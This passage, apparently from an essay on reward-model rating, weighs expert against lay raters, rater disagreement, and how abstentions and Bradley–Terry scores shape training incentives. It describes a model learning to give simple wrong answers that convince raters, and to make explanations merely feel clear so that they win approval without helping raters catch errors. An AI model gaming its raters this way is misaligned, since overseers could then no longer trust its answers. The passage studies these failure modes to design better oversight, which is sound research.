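An evidence lawyer would catch the handrail error without any special form. Expertise also seems to protect people working with AI systems. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), radiologists relied less on the system than other doctors did and coped better with its mistakes.

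Experts are expensive, though. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a collection of test questions for reward models, researchers offered experts $250 an hour and had three of them judge each item. One expert's hourly pay would buy 25 hours of rating at the rate Buçinca and colleagues paid, but extra lay ratings don't help if lay raters share the error. *Multimodal RewardBench* also reports that results improved when researchers told experts to look for major errors and omissions. That instruction suits the handrail answer, whose fault is an omission.

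Experts also disagree with one another. The X-ray findings in Fogliato and colleagues' study came from a collection that 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled independently, with only weak agreement. Experts may also disagree with a system less as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined cases in which an AI system detected a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists disagreed with the system in nearly 30% of these cases at first, and in about 13% by the second year. They may have learned that it was reliable, or they may have started checking less carefully. A developer whose expert raters approve more answers each year faces the same uncertainty. On questions where a model outperforms every specialist, specialists are in the same position as lay raters.

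### What should an answer earn if nobody could follow it?

The main objection is that this could teach a model to avoid difficult answers. Suppose that half the time a model answers a question correctly but in a way raters can't follow, and the other half it gives a simple wrong answer. The simple answer convinces raters and earns one point, while the correct one earns nothing. With a β of 0.5, training would reduce the share of correct answers from 50% to 12%.

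Alternatively, the model could learn to make explanations feel easier to follow, for example by adding a familiar comparison or a friendly summary. This might persuade more raters to tick "I could follow this" without helping them notice errors. The second score would then have the same weakness as the first.

A missing rating differs from a rating of zero. Bradley–Terry scores depend only on comparisons, so leaving out a pair does not raise or lower either answer's score. This removes the direct penalty for difficulty, but the reward model must still score difficult answers during reinforcement learning. It will extrapolate from the easier ones, carrying over any preference for confident wording that raters showed there.

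Abstentions are more useful if the developer uses them to choose who sees the question next. In the example of 100 pairs, the rater who recognises half of her difficult cases could pass 30 pairs to an expert, so that correct but difficult answers among them could earn their full reward. This would cost less than having the expert rate everything. But the rater would not pass on the 30 difficult pairs she wrongly thinks she understood, so the developer would also need to send the expert a random sample of the pairs she kept.

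Some pressure towards simplicity is welcome because readers are better off with explanations they can check. It becomes harmful when a simple wrong answer displaces a correct one. A developer could reduce that risk by rewarding explanations for being easier to follow only when comparing ones that reach the same conclusion. A clear "no" about the handrail would then get no extra reward for being easier to follow than a laborious "yes, if he disputes control".

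To catch explanations that only feel clear, the reward could depend on how well raters apply what they have read to a changed case. A model would then gain by teaching them whatever the test covers. If the landlord denies control in one version of the case and admits it in another, an explanation that leaves out the exception will score badly. Someone who knows the law still has to write the test, but an hour of a lawyer's work could serve hundreds of lay ratings.
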